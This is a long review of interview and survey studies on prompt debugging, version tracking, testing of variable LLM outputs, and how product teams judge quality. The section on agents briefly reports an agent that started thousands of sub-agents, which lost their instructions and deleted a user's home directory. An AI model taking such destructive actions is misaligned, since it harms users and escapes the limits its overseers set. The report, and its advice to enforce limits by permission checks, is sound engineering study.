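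Some of this could happen even if the instructions don't interact. Suppose a model follows each instruction 97% of the time, independently of the others. With five instructions, about 86% of outputs will follow all of them (0.97⁵). With 20, only about 54% will. A developer who keeps adding reasonable rules will therefore see more faulty outputs, even though the model follows each rule as often as before.

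The interviewees described a worse problem, in which an old instruction becomes less effective. This could happen with the call-summary template, which allows three sentences. The developer adds a request for the date of every promise, then one for the customer's exact words if they threaten to cancel, then one for the model number of any faulty device. On a complicated call, the model can't easily fit all this into three sentences, so it either leaves something out or writes a fourth, even though the length limit hasn't changed.

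A model given contradictory instructions still produces a fluent summary, whereas contradictory rules in ordinary code often cause a failure that a programmer can trace. The developer learns of the conflict in a prompt only by rereading outputs to check qualities that used to be fine. The developers in the follow-up by Liang and colleagues often had to look for these conflicts by eye. After changing one part of a prompt, they read the rest to find related passages that also needed to change.

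### Looking for the fault

When a prompt doesn't work as intended, the developer has to find which part of it is causing the problem, a task programmers call fault localisation. In conventional code they can set a breakpoint, which pauses the program at a chosen line so they can inspect the data at that point. One of Liang's interviewees missed having breakpoints, saying "There's no such mechanism for prompts."

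Six of the 20 developers interviewed described making more or less random changes until the fault went away, a practice called shotgun debugging. In the follow-up survey, 81% of respondents said they often or always try out fixes for unwanted behaviour, but only 49% said they often or always debug by comparing two versions of a prompt.

Random changes are a poor way to debug a system whose outputs vary. If a fault appears in 70% of runs and a developer tries six edits that have no effect, running each edit once gives an 88% chance that at least one will seem to cure the fault (1 − 0.7⁶). If the developer runs each edit twice and requires both outputs to be clean, the chance falls to 43%. With five clean runs required, it is about 1%. A developer who stops at the first clean output will often keep a useless edit, and the fault will return. This may partly explain why eight interviewees said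 that their fixes didn't always work.

One interviewee made small changes and tested each, which makes it easier to tell what caused an improvement. To save money, another waited until several small changes had built up before paying for an evaluation. If the score then falls, any of the changes could be the cause.

The fault may lie in the code that builds the prompt rather than in the prompt's wording. Parnin and colleagues found that teams often assembled prompts from templates, rules and examples just before sending them to the model. To find out what the model had received, engineers had to search the logs and trace each piece back to its source. In the observed sessions, one developer who wanted to shorten the input to a coding agent spent more than 55 minutes studying the code that built the prompt. Another developer's agent played a video game badly, partly because the code was giving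 it information about hidden levels, a problem that rewording the prompt would not have fixed.

Interviewees may have under-reported such faults because the researchers had asked them about prompts. Liang and colleagues say that earlier research has not widely acknowledged these faults, but the faults were obvious when someone watched developers work.

Tools have begun to provide part of what the interviewee who mentioned breakpoints wanted. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a debugger that can pause a software development agent before and after each model request or tool call, so a developer can see the model's input and output at that point. This narrows the search to one step of a long run, but doesn't identify the sentence in the prompt that caused the bad reply. Liang and colleagues reviewed 72 research and commercial tools, adding recent ones in October 2026, and found none that helps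 a developer work out which part of a prompt edit caused a change in behaviour.

### Lost versions

Liang's interviewees often branched off from an earlier version of a prompt or went back to one, but three of them struggled to remember previous versions and the outputs those versions had produced. Some couldn't retrieve a prompt they wanted, and others mixed up versions that differed only slightly.

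Seven used Git, the standard system for recording changes to code. Others kept a long text document, a spreadsheet, or files with improvised names. Git works well for the text of a prompt if the developer saves each version there, but developers make many attempts in a playground and copy only the successful ones into the code. Two interviewees reported formatting errors from copying, and one of them found that the same prompt behaved differently in the playground and in the application.

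To make sense of an old prompt, a developer needs its text, the model's name, the settings, the inputs, the outputs, and some note of whether the outputs were good. One interviewee in the follow-up study recorded all changes and results by hand in a spreadsheet, and said that doing this for 100 versions would be "insane". A student who had tried a game-playing agent on several models wanted to return to an earlier model, but couldn't remember which it was and had to look it up on GitHub.

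The reasons for prompt changes are especially easy to lose. *The pain points of building a copilot* (Henley, 2024), a summary by one of Parnin's co-authors, lists keeping track of why prompts changed among the main difficulties and reports that prompts are often just strings of text in the source code. Seven participants in the follow-up wanted to know why they or a colleague had made a change, but only two could recover any reasons, one from memory and the other from the spreadsheet. Without the reason, a developer can't tell whether a strange line is still needed. For example, someone tidying up the prompt that explains code would be tempted to delete the sentence about sixth graders.

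Interviewees said they wanted to compare more than two versions at once, but none of the eight observed developers did so. The researchers had asked interviewees to imagine a magical system that recorded every prompt and output, which may have encouraged them to wish for more than they would use. But comparing many versions by hand is laborious, and the need may not arise in an hour of observation. The observations mainly show that developers manage without such comparisons, often by switching back and forth between two outputs to look for differences.

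### Prompts that work alone and fail together

Developers can stop instructions from interfering with each other by dividing them among several prompts. An engineer interviewed by Parnin and colleagues concluded that it was "a mistake doing too much with one prompt". The prompts can form a chain, in which the output of one becomes part of the input to the next. The telephone company might use one prompt to summarise the call and another to turn the summary into an email to the customer.

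This arrangement creates a different problem, because changes that work separately can fail together. Suppose one developer shortens the summaries by leaving out dates, while a colleague changes the email prompt to state when the promised router will arrive. Each tests the change with the other's old version, and both changes work. When the team combines them, the email prompt requires a date that the summary no longer contains, so the email may lack the date or give an invented one.

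Four of Liang's interviewees had seen prompts break when combined. One, who worked on code generation at a large technology company, said that two changes that worked well separately could produce "a terrible experience" when merged, and nobody could explain why. This developer had begun dividing work with colleagues differently and felt pressure to submit changes first, because whoever submitted second had to make the two sets work together.

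Conventional programs have the same weakness, but a programmer can usually state exactly what one component must pass to another. With prompts, part of the requirements concern tone, length or emphasis, and nobody has written them down. Another of the four, at a startup, regularly tested the prompts together after finding that this predicted how the system would behave in use.

### Agents and prompts written by models

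Interviews from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers now handle prompts more like other software. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software engineering agents between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. The agents' prompts and skills (reusable written instructions for particular tasks) were now files that teams reviewed, tested and stored with the code. One builder said, "when you commit, you commit the Markdown too", referring to a simple text format often used for such instructions. Three quarters of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, so smaller teams may be less orderly.

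The change in storage hasn't removed the older difficulties. An agent's failure can come from the model, the software around it, a tool, or some interaction between them, so there may be no single faulty line to fix. Agents can also lose their instructions during a long run. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for their instructions, lost track of them and deleted the user's home directory. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits in code rather than through the prompt, for example by withholding permission to delete files. About 81% of survey respondents rated this practice as effective. The researchers had suggested it to them, which tends to encourage agreement, but the case for it is strong because a permission check doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

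Model updates remain a problem. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 teams in depth and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. Most relied on prompting an existing model, partly because this survives upgrades better than retraining does. But some prompts fitted one model so closely that switching to a newer one broke the agent, and at least one team kept an old model running alongside the new one.

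Lyu's interviewees also said that rules and fallbacks their teams had built to compensate for a weak model went on constraining the stronger model that replaced it. One interviewee called them "shackles". An unnecessary rule can be harder to notice than a broken prompt, because the outputs may be acceptable but worse than they could be. To find such rules, a developer has to remove them and compare the results, which is much easier if somebody recorded why they were added.

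There is less evidence about developers who let a model write their prompts. In Liang and colleagues' first study, two of the 20 developers interviewed had used a model to suggest or write parts of a prompt. In the follow-up, two participants had AI assistants generate changes to a prompt. Of the deployed agents Pan and colleagues studied, 79% relied on manual prompt construction, though those prompts may include passages that a model drafted. Having a model write prompts is probably more common in 2026. Eighteen of the 20 agent builders in Lyu and colleagues' *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* used coding agents in their daily work, and an agent that edits code can as easily edit the prompts stored next to it. But the paper does not report how many builders let agents edit their prompts.

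*A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025) reports that some researchers who use LLMs to analyse software projects also ask a model to rephrase or restructure their prompts. It warns that refining a prompt with a single model can tailor the prompt to that model's behaviour, and recommends trying it on several. A model can reword a prompt much faster than a developer can, but this only speeds up shotgun debugging, or trying changes without knowing what caused the problem, and doesn't make it more reliable.

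## Interviews with developers on testing outputs that vary

A developer who keeps an edit after one clean output still needs to check later whether the edit worked. Programmers usually do this with unit tests. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one, so a computer can repeat hundreds of tests after every change.

Parnin and colleagues found that engineers tried unit tests on their LLM applications but struggled to write down an expected result when each reply might differ from the last. Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In ordinary software, programmers can often remove the cause, such as two tests that interfere with each other when run in the wrong order. In an LLM application, the model itself produces the variation, so every test looked flaky to these engineers.

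The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2023. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes tests of agents in the same terms, and adds that a developer may be unable to tell a real defect from a chance result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that overall scores changed from run to run even with the temperature set to zero.

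### Seven passes out of ten

One of Parnin's engineers ran every test ten times and counted it as passed if at least seven runs passed. Suppose such a test gives the call-summary application one transcript and checks that the summary mentions the promised router. If a share p of runs is acceptable and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k acceptable runs is

C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

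where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. Adding the results for k = 7, 8, 9 and 10 gives the probability that the test passes. With p = 0.5, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results are equally likely, and 120 + 45 + 10 + 1 = 176 of them contain at least seven passes. The test therefore passes with probability 0.17.

| Share of runs that are acceptable | Probability of passing a single run | Probability of passing at seven of ten |
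|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.99 | above 0.9999 |

The seven-of-ten rule greatly reduces false alarms. If a team has 50 tests and the application gives acceptable output on 90% of runs of each, running every test once has a more than 99% chance of producing at least one failure. Under the rule, the chance is still 47%, even though the application hasn't changed. A developer who sees one failed test should therefore repeat all ten runs before editing the prompt. A test with 90% acceptable runs fails the rule twice in a row about once in 6,000 tries, whereas one that has dropped to 50% does so 69% of the time.

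The rule usually detects large drops but usually misses moderate ones. When the share of acceptable runs falls from 90% to 50%, the test fails with probability 0.83, but when it falls to 70%, the probability is only 0.35. If the share fell from 99% to 90%, the test would still pass 99% of the time, even though the telephone company, at 10,000 calls a day, would go from about 100 bad summaries a day to 1,000.

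Reducing ten results to one pass or fail discards much of the information in them. Recording the number of acceptable runs requires no extra runs. Across 50 tests of ten runs each, a fall in the acceptable rate from 99% to 90% lowers the expected number of acceptable runs from 495 to 450 out of 500, far more than chance would explain.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, so it doesn't apply to the near-identical replies a model gives at a temperature near zero. Even with independent runs, ten runs on one transcript don't show how the model will do on the next. Another engineer in Parnin's study warned that success in one scenario didn't guarantee success in another.

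Results from agents suggest that success rates differ widely between inputs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a benchmark on which an agent succeeded on 60% of single runs but passed all eight runs on only 25% of tasks. If its success rate were 60% on every task, it would pass all eight runs on about 2% of them (0.6⁸). The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and much worse than 60% on others. A team with money for 500 runs will therefore usually learn more about overall quality from 500 different inputs than from 50 inputs run ten times each, though repeats help show whether a particular fault has been fixed.

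### Checking form instead of content

The engineer with the seven-of-ten rule also tested the structure of replies more than their contents, for instance by checking whether the model had cut code short. Such checks, like the sentence count and the card-number search for call summaries, work however the model words its reply, but they would not catch a summary that promises a refund instead of a router.

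Parnin and colleagues call this metamorphic testing, but they use the term loosely. Checking a property that every output should have is closer to property-based testing. Metamorphic testing strictly means comparing the outputs for related inputs. For example, a tester could change the customer's name in a transcript and check that the new summary includes the same problem and promise as the original. The tester doesn't need to know the right summary to do this.

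Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, four of whom paraphrased their test inputs to cope with the model's variation. This gives them the pairs of inputs that metamorphic testing needs. When outputs are open-ended, metamorphic testing makes them easier to judge, but a reader or an LLM judge still has to decide whether two differently worded summaries agree.

### Making test data by hand

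Two engineers in Parnin's study kept spreadsheets with hundreds of example inputs, each with several outputs. They had to update the spreadsheets by hand whenever the prompt or model changed. For example, updating a spreadsheet of 300 inputs with three outputs each would take seven and a half hours if a person spent 30 seconds reading each output.

Fourteen of Liang's 20 interviewees had to make their own test data because public benchmarks didn't match their tasks. They collected material from the internet or their own organisation, or labelled examples. One interviewee ran a prompt on three or four examples by hand, then on 50 to 100 once a proper test set-up was in place, and said testing on 50 cases gave more confidence.

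The added confidence is justified for common faults. A fault that affects 10% of calls has a 66% chance of not appearing in four random inputs, but only a 0.5% chance of not appearing in 50. A fault that affects 1% of calls has a 37% chance of not appearing even in 100. These are best-case figures, because the developer still has to notice the fault when it appears. Thirteen of the 20 developers judged outputs at least partly by reading them. One developer of a voice-memo summariser would talk to a phone for about ten minutes and check whether the summary made sense.

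Adding test cases is of limited use if they don't resemble what users will send. Developers have to choose test inputs before the application has users, and one said this meant having "to predict how people are going to use" it. Another said a prompt that had seemed really good gave terrible results on a completely different set of inputs.

Six interviewees divided the possible inputs into categories and picked examples from each. The telephone company could do this with billing disputes, faulty devices and cancellations, which would ensure that it tested some cancellations even if they are rare. But developers can only include categories they think of. They may leave out calls in which a customer switches between two languages because nobody in the office makes such calls. Three interviewees said that after release, their applications worked less well for culturally diverse audiences.

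Developers therefore looked for people who would use the application differently from themselves. Five asked colleagues to try to break it, and six used feedback from users. Three had a model generate more test inputs, which takes much less effort, but a model asked for typical customer calls may leave out the same unusual calls the developer forgot. User feedback is the most realistic source, though it arrives only after some users have received bad outputs.

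Pan and colleagues studied 20 teams building AI agents in depth and found that only five had a test set. Four of the five had adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts label examples from scratch. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to use, and two spent months collecting and labelling their own. Others tested different versions on users and observed the results, but some consequences appear late. For example, mistakes by an AI agent for insurance may become visible only when the insurer loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

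### Labels that colleagues dispute

A team can also pay people to label outputs as good or bad. One engineer in Parnin's study had people label about 10,000 responses. The company outsourced the work because it was "mind numbingly boring", and the engineer then had to find out whether there was a budget for it.

The engineer said that more labels are always better, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If half of the outputs are good, labeling 100 chosen at random measures that share to within about ten percentage points, labeling 1,000 to within about three, and labeling 10,000 to within about one. Few decisions about a prompt need one-point precision, although a large set helps when a team wants separate figures for many kinds of input. Labels also apply only to particular responses, so when the prompt changes and the model produces new ones, the old labels no longer show how good the application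 is.

Labels can also be wrong. One of Liang's interviewees said that some colleagues gave incorrect labels because they didn't know the task well enough to recognise the expected result. Someone who knows the task better can fix this fairly easily, but the problem is harder when knowledgeable people disagree. Two interviewees said the right label could be unclear, and one called the boundary of a category "fuzzy".

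The technician and the manager who want different things from a call summary would also disagree about which summaries to label "complete". If they agree on 85% of summaries, an application that always satisfied the technician would score only 85% by the manager's labels, and no change to the prompt could raise both scores to 100%. Collecting more labels wouldn't settle whom the summaries are for, so the team has to decide that first.

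### Deciding what is good enough

The engineers in Parnin's study had no agreed way to measure whether an application was good enough to release, or even whether one version was better than another. One wondered where to draw the line between getting a correct result and overspending to make it perfect.

Parnin and colleagues don't report why the engineer chose seven out of ten as the threshold. A sensible threshold depends on the harm a failure does. Hardly anyone will mind if three summaries in ten run to a fourth sentence, but the company can't use an application that includes a card number that often. For personal data, even ten clean runs in a row are weak evidence, since an application that leaks in 20% of runs will produce ten clean ones 11% of the time. To be 95% confident that the leak rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean runs in a row.

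Another engineer's team gave outputs letter grades. The engineer acknowledged that grading introduces biases and said averaging reduced them somewhat. Parnin and colleagues don't report whether the team averaged over several people or several outputs. Averaging several people's grades for the same output cancels out some of the difference between strict and lenient graders, but not a bias they all share. If one person grades many outputs, the average still reflects that person's strictness and other biases.

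An average can also hide a disagreement the team needs to know about. If the technician gives a summary an A and the manager gives it a C, its average is B, the same as a summary that both graded B. The grades are still useful for comparing versions, provided the same people grade both and don't know which version they are grading.

Six of Liang's interviewees had models produce scores instead. One used a scale from 0 to 100 and estimated that about 10% of test failures were scoring errors by the model. A numeric score makes it easy to set a threshold, such as 80, but someone still has to read outputs that scored 75 and 85 to find out whether the difference matters.

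### What the tests cost

In 2023, an engineer interviewed for Parnin's study estimated that each test cost 1 to 2 cents to run and said the costs added up. At that rate, running 50 tests ten times each would cost $5 to $10, and repeating this after each of 20 edits in a day would cost $100 to $200.

These amounts are small compared with an engineer's pay, but they changed how people worked. One engineer who tried to automate testing had to stop because of the cost, and went back to running a few tests by hand after large changes. This saves money, but regressions are found later. Another engineer's team suspended its tests, including manual ones, because they were slowing down the service that customers used.

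Testing only after large changes also misses changes made by the model's provider. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updated the model without notice. A suite of 50 seven-of-ten tests would reveal such a drop at once, with about 16 failures. But the team would have no reason to run the suite if their own prompt and code hadn't changed.

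Simple tests can now be very cheap. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports making 16,564 calls to eight mostly small models for $5.35, or about 0.03 cents a call. At that price, the 500 runs would cost 16 cents. But a team has to test the model it will use, and prices for the stronger models have fallen much less since 2023. *TraceBench* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A 2,000-token prompt with a 100-token summary would cost 1.3 cents, which is within the range the engineer gave in 2023. It would cost more if the model reasoned at length before answering.

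Testing an agent costs far more, because a single task may involve dozens of model calls. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that running an agent using GPT 5.2 Codex on 500 coding tasks cost $225, or 45 cents per task. Running every task ten times would cost $2,250. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over a benchmark with longer tasks can cost over $2,200, and that many practitioners can't afford frequent evaluation when a project needs dozens of passes.

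The usual way to save money is to run each task once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer, did this, following an earlier benchmark on which a run could cost thousands of dollars. This is defensible for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, because chance errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that the score from a single run could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. A gain of two or three points after a developer edits a prompt may therefore be due to chance.

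Choosing tests carefully saves money with less loss of information. Asgari and colleagues sorted coding tasks into categories by features such as length and the software project they came from, then took one from each category in turn. The method automates what six of Liang's interviewees did by hand. In Asgari and colleagues' example, running 100 of the 500 tasks cost $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the rate for all 500. That was a favourable case, though, and the method had the lowest typical error on only five of the ten benchmarks they tried.

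Finding faults and estimating overall quality call for different test sets. Asgari and colleagues had an LLM pick the tasks it judged hardest, and 53% of those tasks revealed failures, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. A developer looking for something to fix would want the hard tasks, but reporting the score on them as the agent's success rate would make the agent look much worse than it is.

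### Testing practice in 2026

Many companies still test roughly as the engineers described in 2023. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Lu, Xu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI companies connected with a startup accelerator (*AlphaEval*, 2026). Nine relied solely on inspecting small sets of sample cases by hand, and seven had no explicit criteria. In 19, developers did the testing alongside their other work.

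Lu and colleagues stress that only three companies had a structured test set with automated evaluation. The true number is probably higher, because each company chose only one level on a scale of maturity. Six more chose the highest level, at which a company compares versions on real users and feeds the results back into development, and some of these presumably had automated tests too. But even nine companies would be only a third of those surveyed. Seventeen companies reported low confidence that an updated version was better than the previous one, and two reported none.

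Open-source projects test the ordinary code around the model much more than the model's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, while prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Developers often avoided variation in the model's replies by substituting a fixed reply, or allowed for it by checking only that a reply contained an expected item. They rarely used tools designed for testing outputs that vary.

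Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found that 87% of 157 open-source agent projects had conventional tests and 50% had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial test. This is a more favourable picture than Hasan and colleagues give, but the findings are compatible because Dai and colleagues counted projects and Hasan and colleagues counted tests. A project with 500 ordinary tests and one evaluation script counts as having an evaluation, but the script hardly changes the share of tests that involve prompts. Neither count could include tests that teams keep in private spreadsheets.

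Variation in the outputs doesn't fully explain why developers neglect testing. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the code in ten large agents that reads the model's output and acts on it. A programmer can test this code repeatably by giving it a fixed reply, such as one with a missing field, and checking that the code handles it correctly. Existing tests ran only 44% of the code's lines on average, with a range of 5% to 93% across agents. Xiong and colleagues then generated more tests automatically and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

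## Interviews with product teams on judging quality and acting on results

Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before an application is tested, and someone has to act on the results. In a company, these are often different people. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a wider range of them than the studies of developers did: six researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two people in marketing. These 19 participants worked on products such as legal search tools, voice controls for cars and software that turns clinical conversations into reports. They judged the whole product, including its interface and how it looked up documents.

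One evaluation often has to serve several purposes. An engineer may want to know whether a new prompt is better, while a manager needs figures to win more funding or show that the product complies with the EU's AI Act. The manager's figures may not help the engineer compare prompts.

### Ten ways of evaluating a product

Van der Maden and colleagues sorted what participants described into ten practices.

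| Group | Practice | Participants who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out evaluations | Vibe checks | 12 |
| | Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| | Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| | Running automated tests | 13 |
| Designing evaluations | Turning broad qualities into things to check | 14 |
| | Choosing metrics | 14 |
| | Turning one-off methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Organising the work | Agreeing with colleagues on what to evaluate | 13 |
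| | Recording and sharing methods | 6 |
| | Arguing for time and money to evaluate | 10 |

The counts don't measure how much participants relied on each practice. The "automated tests" category, for example, includes looking at a public leaderboard to narrow the choice of model. One engineer called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the team's own product. Only three participants were actively using LLM judges, for instance to check whether a chatbot's answers matched the documents it had found. A data scientist had decided against them because a judge's grade was a "black box".

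User feedback was the most common practice, but six participants doubted the value of simple signals such as a thumbs up or down. A lawyer who gives a legal search tool a thumbs down might mean that it cited the wrong case or misread a relevant one. One team added a menu of likely complaints, which helps only with complaints the team anticipated.

Teams learned more by watching people use the product. A researcher working on a car's voice interface described sessions in which the system did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers watching thought this was a bug, but the user was delighted and said, "It just did what I wanted."

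Teams often used experts instead of a fixed test set. Lawyers checked legal answers, and interior designers used a platform built by an intern to score the accuracy of a retail product. Teams returned to the same experts as the product changed, so the experts could judge whether it was improving.

### Turning a vibe into a criterion

One participant called vibe checks "irreplaceable", but only three of the 12 who used them could explain fairly clearly how they did them. Without such an explanation, colleagues can't repeat or dispute the check.

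The designer of a creative writing assistant organized her vibe checks in a huge spreadsheet. She ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and gave each output a mark out of ten, based on whether it would sound like a real person if she said it aloud and whether it sounded like the character in her head. She then used the marks to pick the best prompt. The spreadsheet made the comparison fairer because she didn't have to remember earlier outputs. But the marks still depended on her idea of each character, and a low mark didn't show what was wrong with a line.

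A researcher at an educational platform described "trying to sort of dissect my vibing". When he disliked an output, he asked himself why and added the answer to a list of quality markers. He then gave the list to an LLM as grading criteria. He found the LLM's scores less useful than its examples of where a text was strong or weak, and he made the final decision himself.

The manager at the telephone company could do the same with call summaries. Suppose the manager reads "The customer was unhappy with the service" in one summary, finds it irritating, and realizes on reflection that it leaves out what the customer was unhappy about. The manager can then write down the criterion "States the cause of the complaint", which a colleague or an LLM judge can apply to the next thousand summaries.

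A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement used vibe checks to decide what other people should grade. He first tried prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generated many outputs with different prompts, models and temperatures and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

Some of the participants' refinements were less successful. One team turned "appropriate" into "appropriate tone and persona for context", which still leaves a grader to decide what is appropriate. Another turned "useful" into "saves money or improves quality", but nobody can tell from an output alone whether it will save money. Even a precise criterion may not work for every product. A list of forbidden words is an easy way to check for offensive content, but it doesn't suit a product that handles a music catalogue, where lyrics and artists' names legitimately contain those words.

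People who compare models for their own use also rely on vibe checks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers recruited through social media, and 82% had tested models this way. When judging outputs, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the output fitted into their work. The researchers concluded that people personalize both the inputs they try and the criteria they apply.

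They then automated both steps. An LLM rewrote tasks from coding benchmarks to suit four imaginary users, and LLM judges compared pairs of models from each user's point of view. When judging for a beginner, they preferred GPT-5.1 to GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original tasks, 6% on tasks rewritten without personalisation, and 77% on tasks rewritten for a beginner. If real users' preferences shift by a similar amount, a public ranking will be a poor guide to which model suits a particular product. But no real beginners took part, so the experiment mainly shows how much a task's framing affects LLM judges.

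### Colleagues who want to measure different things

Ten participants in van der Maden and colleagues' study struggled to agree with their coworkers on what an evaluation was for. A researcher working on legal documents described four groups with different concerns. The employer worried most about hallucinations (statements the model had made up), the technical staff wanted to know whether their settings were right, and the vendor and the users each cared about something else. The technical staff might be pleased if a technical score rose from 80% to 95%, but nobody could say what that improvement did for users.

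A researcher at a company that makes case management software called a meeting to find out what everyone meant by evaluation. The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something very different. The group eventually settled on groundedness, which means that the customer's own documents support the answer. The product managers found it the easiest option to understand and the one "they were rejecting the least".

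This was a sensible start, because people who share even a narrow measure can at least discuss the same outputs. But a criterion that nobody rejects can leave out what each group cares about most. Suppose the telephone company has an assistant that answers staff questions by searching company documents. When someone asks how long a customer has to return a router, the assistant finds last year's policy and answers "30 days", although the limit is now 14. The answer matches a company document, so a team that tracked only groundedness would count it as a success even though it is wrong.

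Teams also choose measures because they are easy to explain. A data scientist working on content moderation reported results as an F1 score so that colleagues would have a single number to look at. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that deserved flagging, with recall, the share of comments deserving it that the system flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

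A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72. Only 10% of the comments it flags are harmless, but it misses 40% of the harmful ones. If the two figures are reversed, the F1 score is the same, but the filter misses only 10% of the harmful comments and 40% of what it flags is harmless. The first filter needs to be stricter and the second more lenient, so an engineer needs to see precision and recall separately.

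Most of this evidence comes from what participants said about past meetings. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that the first author joined for 12 weeks. Three developers at an American university were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. They drafted criteria from online best-practice guides, found the criteria too generic, and held three workshops, each with two teaching experts, to improve them.

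The experts' task was to improve the criteria that an LLM judge would use to grade the chatbot, but several kept grading the chatbot themselves. One said it had taken a minute to work out "what we were actually evaluating". When they disagreed with the judge's scores, they made minor changes to the wording of the criteria, but they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether the changes made a difference. One expert suggested making the changes live, which would have shown immediately whether the judge now applied a criterion as an expert would.

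### Results that don't show what to change

Even when a team agrees on what to measure, it may not know what to do with the results. Van der Maden and colleagues found this problem, which they call the results-actionability gap, in 17 of their 19 interviews and attribute it to two causes.

Some results are too vague to show what needs fixing. One team asked a variety of people to try a chatbot that supported training, and a young Black woman said it seemed "really patronizing". The team hadn't thought so, but they accepted that they needed to address it. The cause could have been the tone the prompt asked for, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order in which it asked questions. The team could have narrowed down the cause by asking her which replies she meant. If she had pointed to three that explained something she had just said she knew, they would have had a much better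 idea of what to fix.

Other results are precise but could have any of several causes. The telephone company's assistant might say "30 days" for at least four reasons:

- The search step found last year's policy and missed the current one.
- A few-shot example in the prompt template mentions 30 days.
- A setting limits how much of each document reaches the model, and the return period is in the part that was cut.
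- The model received the right passage and ignored it.

All four produce the same wrong answer and the same low score. One data scientist asked, "Which dials do I change?", and a designer said it was very hard to improve on a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing what had caused it.

A developer can often trace a single wrong answer to its cause by replacing one part by hand. If the assistant answers correctly once the developer pastes the current policy into the prompt, the search step or the length setting was at fault. If it still answers "30 days", the example and the model are the next places to look. This takes a few minutes per answer. A score of 4.6 is an average over many answers that may have failed for different reasons, so the developer has to trace several of them before knowing which repair would raise the score most.

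Some of the quotations describe a third problem, which better tracing wouldn't solve. The researcher whose company had settled on groundedness asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5. The best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody replied when she asked whether they would withdraw the product. The team hadn't decided in advance what score was unacceptable. A data scientist described colleagues who learned of faults late in development and released the product anyway. The count of 17 includes cases like these, so it doesn't show how many teams would benefit from better diagnostic tools.

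### Attempts to close the gap

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three strategies. The first is to plan the evaluation along with the product. For each component, the team writes down its most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. For the assistant's search step, they might write that it could return an outdated policy, that checking document dates would reveal this, and that they could fix it by excluding old versions. One data scientist used a more thorough method called system-theoretic process analysis. He listed the outcomes to avoid, derived requirements from them and linked every test to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet.

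The second strategy is to keep records. Teams can write down informal observations as ideas to test, update their criteria in a weekly half-hour meeting, and ask experts to explain why an output is wrong instead of only marking it wrong. The third is to change one thing at a time and record the date, the effect and whether the team kept it.

Changing one thing at a time can fail when two faults have the same effect. Suppose the assistant's search step returns the old policy and the prompt also contains the misleading example. Repairing only the search may not help, because the model may still copy "30 days" from the example. Removing only the example won't help, because the search still returns the old policy. A developer who undoes every change that doesn't improve the answer would discard two correct repairs. It would be safer to test each component directly, for instance by checking whether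 the search now returns the current policy, and to keep a repair that works even if the answer hasn't improved.

The three strategies are reasonable, but the interviews are weak evidence that they work. The researchers say they drew the strategies from successful teams, yet all but two participants reported the gap. They credit one engineer's team with having evaluation tools before it built the product, but the engineer said only that a team has to do this, and he said his own team's evaluation had not been formalised. He also asked how to use evaluation results "to inform the decisions going forward".

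For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners in South Korea before testing a related idea in an experiment. The practitioners alternated between quick gut checks and expensive formal evaluations. At one company, three developers would spend an hour or two trying about 100 queries and finalize the prompt if the results looked good. At another, people could review outputs properly only about once a month. The practitioners often kept their test cases in informal lists that were not systematically linked to prompt changes.

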